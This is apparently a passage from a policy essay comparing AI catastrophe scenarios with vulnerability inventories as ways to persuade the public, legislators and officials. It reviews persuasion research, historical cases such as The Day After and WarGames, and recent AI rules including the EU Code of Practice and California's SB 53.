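The same team, who work in campaigning and communications, showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. The theme mattered more than the style. One message that did badly was a brief story about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. The test measured what people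 found compelling, not whether they later signed a petition. A one-line claim about extinction is also very different from a worked-out scenario.

### Being believed

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better record. Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no difference.

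This last result is awkward for people who write careful scenarios. If the reasoning adds nothing to the persuasive effect of the picture, a badly reasoned scenario may be as convincing as a good one. The conjunction fallacy, which makes detailed stories seem more likely, also suggests this.

Whether stories or statistics are more persuasive depends partly on how emotionally engaged people are. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which combined the results of 61 papers, found that stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because a threat was severe, concerned their health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild or affected somebody else. An AI catastrophe would be severe, but many people think of it as remote, so the analysis does not clearly favour either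 kind of evidence. Environmental messages face a similar difficulty, and *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) found that stories in such messages increased both people's perception of risk and their intention to act.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make remote risks personal. In their first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, an AI system helped some participants write about their own lives in a future where funding cuts to medical training had left them waiting 14 months for a specialist. Others read a fixed story about how research had cured a girl's cancer, or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 adults, replaced the funding cuts with a cyberattack on satellites. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

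| Comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt: personal story against fixed story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt: personal story against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy: personal story against fixed story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy: personal story against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

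A difference of 0.38 means that the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the risk than about 65% of those who read the fixed one. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of the fixed story's own effect. Compared with unrelated writing, the fixed story made the risk feel closer by 0.44 and 0.52, but changed support for the policy by only −0.06 and 0.13. Published AI scenarios are also fixed stories, so they may make a danger feel real to readers without changing what those readers want a government to do.

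Critics have also argued that catastrophe scenarios distract people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Doomsday warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about present problems, such as misinformation and lost jobs, stayed high.

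Arguments about catastrophe seem to persuade people most when they haven't heard them before. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 50% to about 70%, though the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. Soares gave the talk, the audience had chosen to come, and there was no control group, so the measured size of the effect is unreliable. The difference between newcomers and experts is more believable, because *Why do Experts Disagree on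 Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found no clear change among AI experts who read articles on AI safety.

Campaigners have started using real incidents to introduce hypothetical ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The firm recommends talking first about current problems such as harm to children, then about the Hugging Face break-in, and last about future catastrophe. Focus groups can help someone write a message, but they are too small to measure its effect.

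### Trials with officials

Imagining an outcome can lead people to act. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that about 47% of homeowners who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits. But these homeowners were making a choice for their own homes. Stories have been much less effective at persuading officials, who decide how to spend other people's money.

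In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested messages about affordable childcare on 623 US state legislators. Some read a story about a Denver couple who could not find care for their two children. Others read the same argument without the couple, both combined, or nothing. The story did not increase support for the policies. On a seven-point scale, legislators who read the story were 0.36 points less willing to promote the policies than those who read nothing. The same messages had increased support among the general public.

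In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) gave each of 331 local officials one of four briefs on how zoning could reduce obesity. The brief that told a story held readers' attention about as well as the ordinary brief (72% against 73%). But only 31.7% of those who read the story thought it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary brief. The study found no clear difference in how likely officials were to use the two briefs.

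Only one of these trials measured officials' behaviour. In *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023) invited 263 officials and advisers in Canada's Northwest Territories to a ten-minute online briefing. Half of the invitations included stories about two women affected by government policies. Fourteen people in each group accepted, but only four of those who had received the stories attended, compared with ten of the others. When the organisers telephoned people who had not replied, they heard mostly practical reasons, such as travel, other work or the briefing falling in the hunting season.

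These results are weak evidence that stories backfire. The attendance result depends on 14 people and could easily be chance, the fall in legislators' willingness was barely statistically significant, and most of the officials the American researchers contacted did not take part. The results are better evidence that stories have no large advantage. They also give little support to Roger Johnston's rule of thumb that threats scare organisations into action, although these stories were about childcare and zoning, not catastrophes.

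Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators may distrust stories because they use stories themselves and have to weigh each request against a budget. They propose that advocates sometimes tell the story to voters, who can then press their representatives. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a review, describes a study in which legislative staff preferred briefs based on stories while legislators preferred briefs based on data. *Using narratives to impact health policy-making*, another review, found a lack of experiments in real policymaking.

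In the zoning trial, 92% of officials considered data about their own area important when choosing what to work on, and 89% said the same of cost-effectiveness. An inventory can supply both kinds of information, which a scenario about an unnamed country cannot. For example, a regional health minister could learn from an inventory that 14 local hospitals depend on one AI model, that none can work for a day without it, and what a manual fallback would cost.

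Direct lobbying about extinction has nevertheless had some success. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Public support is a much smaller commitment than passing a law, however, and nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have supported a campaign about ordinary safeguards.

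The post argues that extinction is still the wrong subject for a public campaign. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, describe that concern as steady at around 60%, so the trend is too uncertain to show whether the post is right.

### What stories did to leaders

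The best-known case of a story affecting a leader is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Ronald Reagan watched it in October 1983, about six weeks before it aired to some 100 million Americans. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed", and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war.

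The diary is good evidence that the film affected his mood, but much weaker evidence that it changed his policy, because he already believed in deterrence, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast. Reagan also received a sobering briefing on American war plans that autumn, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985. Either could have done more than the film to bring about the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of nuclear missiles, though people often credit the film with helping. They sometimes mention a telegram in which Reagan thanked the director, Nicholas Meyer, but Meyer has called it a myth.

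The film's effect on the public is doubtful too. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions. Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success, but think it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Audiences for an AI takeover scenario would have no comparable memories.

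A different film is more likely to have changed policy. In June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports that Reagan asked his top general a few days later whether this could happen. The general looked into it and told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

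Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the research institute RAND, had already warned in 1967 that computers with remote users were open to intruders, and the film's writers consulted him. His technical warning had not reached a president in 16 years. The film reached Reagan, but it would have achieved little if the general's staff had found nothing wrong. Their review of real systems turned Reagan's question into a directive.

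*AI 2027* also reached the US vice president. In May 2025, about seven weeks after its publication, JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might ever need to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Two months later, the administration published an AI plan that emphasised faster development and fewer regulations. Vance had read the scenario and could discuss its central dilemma, but nothing public shows that it changed a decision.

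In crisis exercises, officials act out a scenario. RAND has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, first on the spread of nuclear weapons and recently on AI. In the AI games, players act as the president's senior advisers. One game begins with cyberattacks on American infrastructure, and the players don't know whether a foreign state, criminals or an AI system is behind them. Some of the lessons RAND drew, such as making infrastructure more resilient, would help in all three cases.

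RAND can document how players behaved during the game, but what they do when they return to work is harder to trace. Experience elsewhere is discouraging. In 2016, British ministers and officials practised for an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. It produced 22 lessons, and by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight.

### How scenarios lose their audience

Readers can dismiss a scenario as fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth, and that familiar films make an AI takeover seem like a superhero story. They did not test this on readers of *AI 2027*, but the worry is reasonable for any scenario that depends on AI speeding up AI research.

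A persuasive scenario can also lead decision-makers to focus on one path to catastrophe, as Britain's influenza scenario did. A minister who has played a game about stolen AI models may pay for better security against theft and overlook the risk of faulty updates.

Dates are another risk, because many people remember the title of *AI 2027* but not its writers' own forecasts. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his estimate of when AI might destroy humanity. A reader could easily have concluded that the danger had passed, but the forecasts then moved earlier again. Precise figures can damage a risk assessment in the same way, as the backlash against the Reactor Safety Study's summary showed.

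### Why people ignore lists, and how one lasted

A list of weaknesses contains no dated predictions that could prove wrong, and it fits the way organisations already work. An auditor can check an item, an organisation can budget for it, and a manager can be responsible for it. But lists are often dull, and they seldom give anyone a reason to act this year.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Updating Mental Models of Risk* gives the example of the Texas power grid. Officials knew it was vulnerable to winter storms and disregarded the warnings. In February 2021, a week of freezing weather shut down much of the state's electricity generation, and hundreds of people died. Federal regulators had recommended better protection against cold after a smaller freeze in 2011, but Texas did not require power plants to add it until four months after the 2021 disaster. The article argues that lawmakers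 usually respond to the most recent and dramatic event. If so, a disaster persuades them more than a scenario or a list of vulnerabilities does, and the practical question is how to get vulnerabilities repaired before a disaster happens.

Central banks have found a partial answer. The Bank of England has published regular reports on financial weaknesses since 1996, but before the 2008 crisis it could do little more than warn. Mervyn King, its governor at the time, compared the Bank to a church whose congregation comes for weddings and burials but ignores the sermons in between. Parliament then created a committee inside the Bank that must review the financial system on a fixed schedule and can order banks to hold more capital. In 2023, banks were required to hold extra capital equal to 2% of their risk-weighted British lending, although no crisis had prompted the requirement.

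This monitoring has survived because the law requires named people to look for weaknesses and allows them to act, so they don't have to win everyone's attention each time. They may still choose not to act. The Federal Reserve, which monitors similar weaknesses, can impose a similar requirement on American banks but has never set it above zero.

### What the rule-makers adopted

Recent AI rules combine the two methods. They tend to define the dangers they cover by naming catastrophes, and to require companies to adopt general safeguards.

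The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies most openly on scenarios. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other risks on a similar scale. For each risk, they write scenarios of how it could happen, test the model, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error.

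California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a narrower definition. A "catastrophic risk" is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in January 2027, are similar.

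| Rule | Provisions that depend on named catastrophes | Provisions that apply whatever the cause |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Scenarios and tests for the four dangers | A search for other risks, protection of models against theft, reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Published plans for catastrophic risk, reports of specified incidents within 15 days, most protection for whistleblowers | Protection of unreleased models against theft, basic facts about each new model |
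| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Registration of large developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety plans similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House commitments of September 2026 | None among the steps with deadlines | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |

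The White House commitments are the closest to a pure vulnerability approach. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to them without having to agree on how a disaster might happen. However, the commitments are voluntary, and a company can have a safety team in name only.

Naming catastrophes keeps a law short and its burden limited, which may help it pass, but it also leaves gaps. The Sunday update killed patients in dozens of hospitals, but it would probably fall outside California's definition however many people died. The model did not escape anyone's control or help anyone build a weapon, and approving a wrong dose that a doctor then signs is not murder. The definition also excludes the death of a single chatbot user. California addressed that danger in a separate law, SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express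 suicidal thoughts. The mother of the Florida boy who had talked to a Character.AI chatbot campaigned for it. Unlike most catastrophe scenarios, her story was about a real death and came with a specific safeguard.

The EU's code would probably catch more of these cases, though only after the harm has occurred, because it calls for reports of deaths and serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, with no minimum of 50 victims.

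None of this proves which method persuaded the legislators. They may have chosen audits and published plans because companies objected less to these than to limits on what they could build, or because courts can enforce them. If an Illinois auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety plan, the audit will not cover any danger the company left out of the plan.
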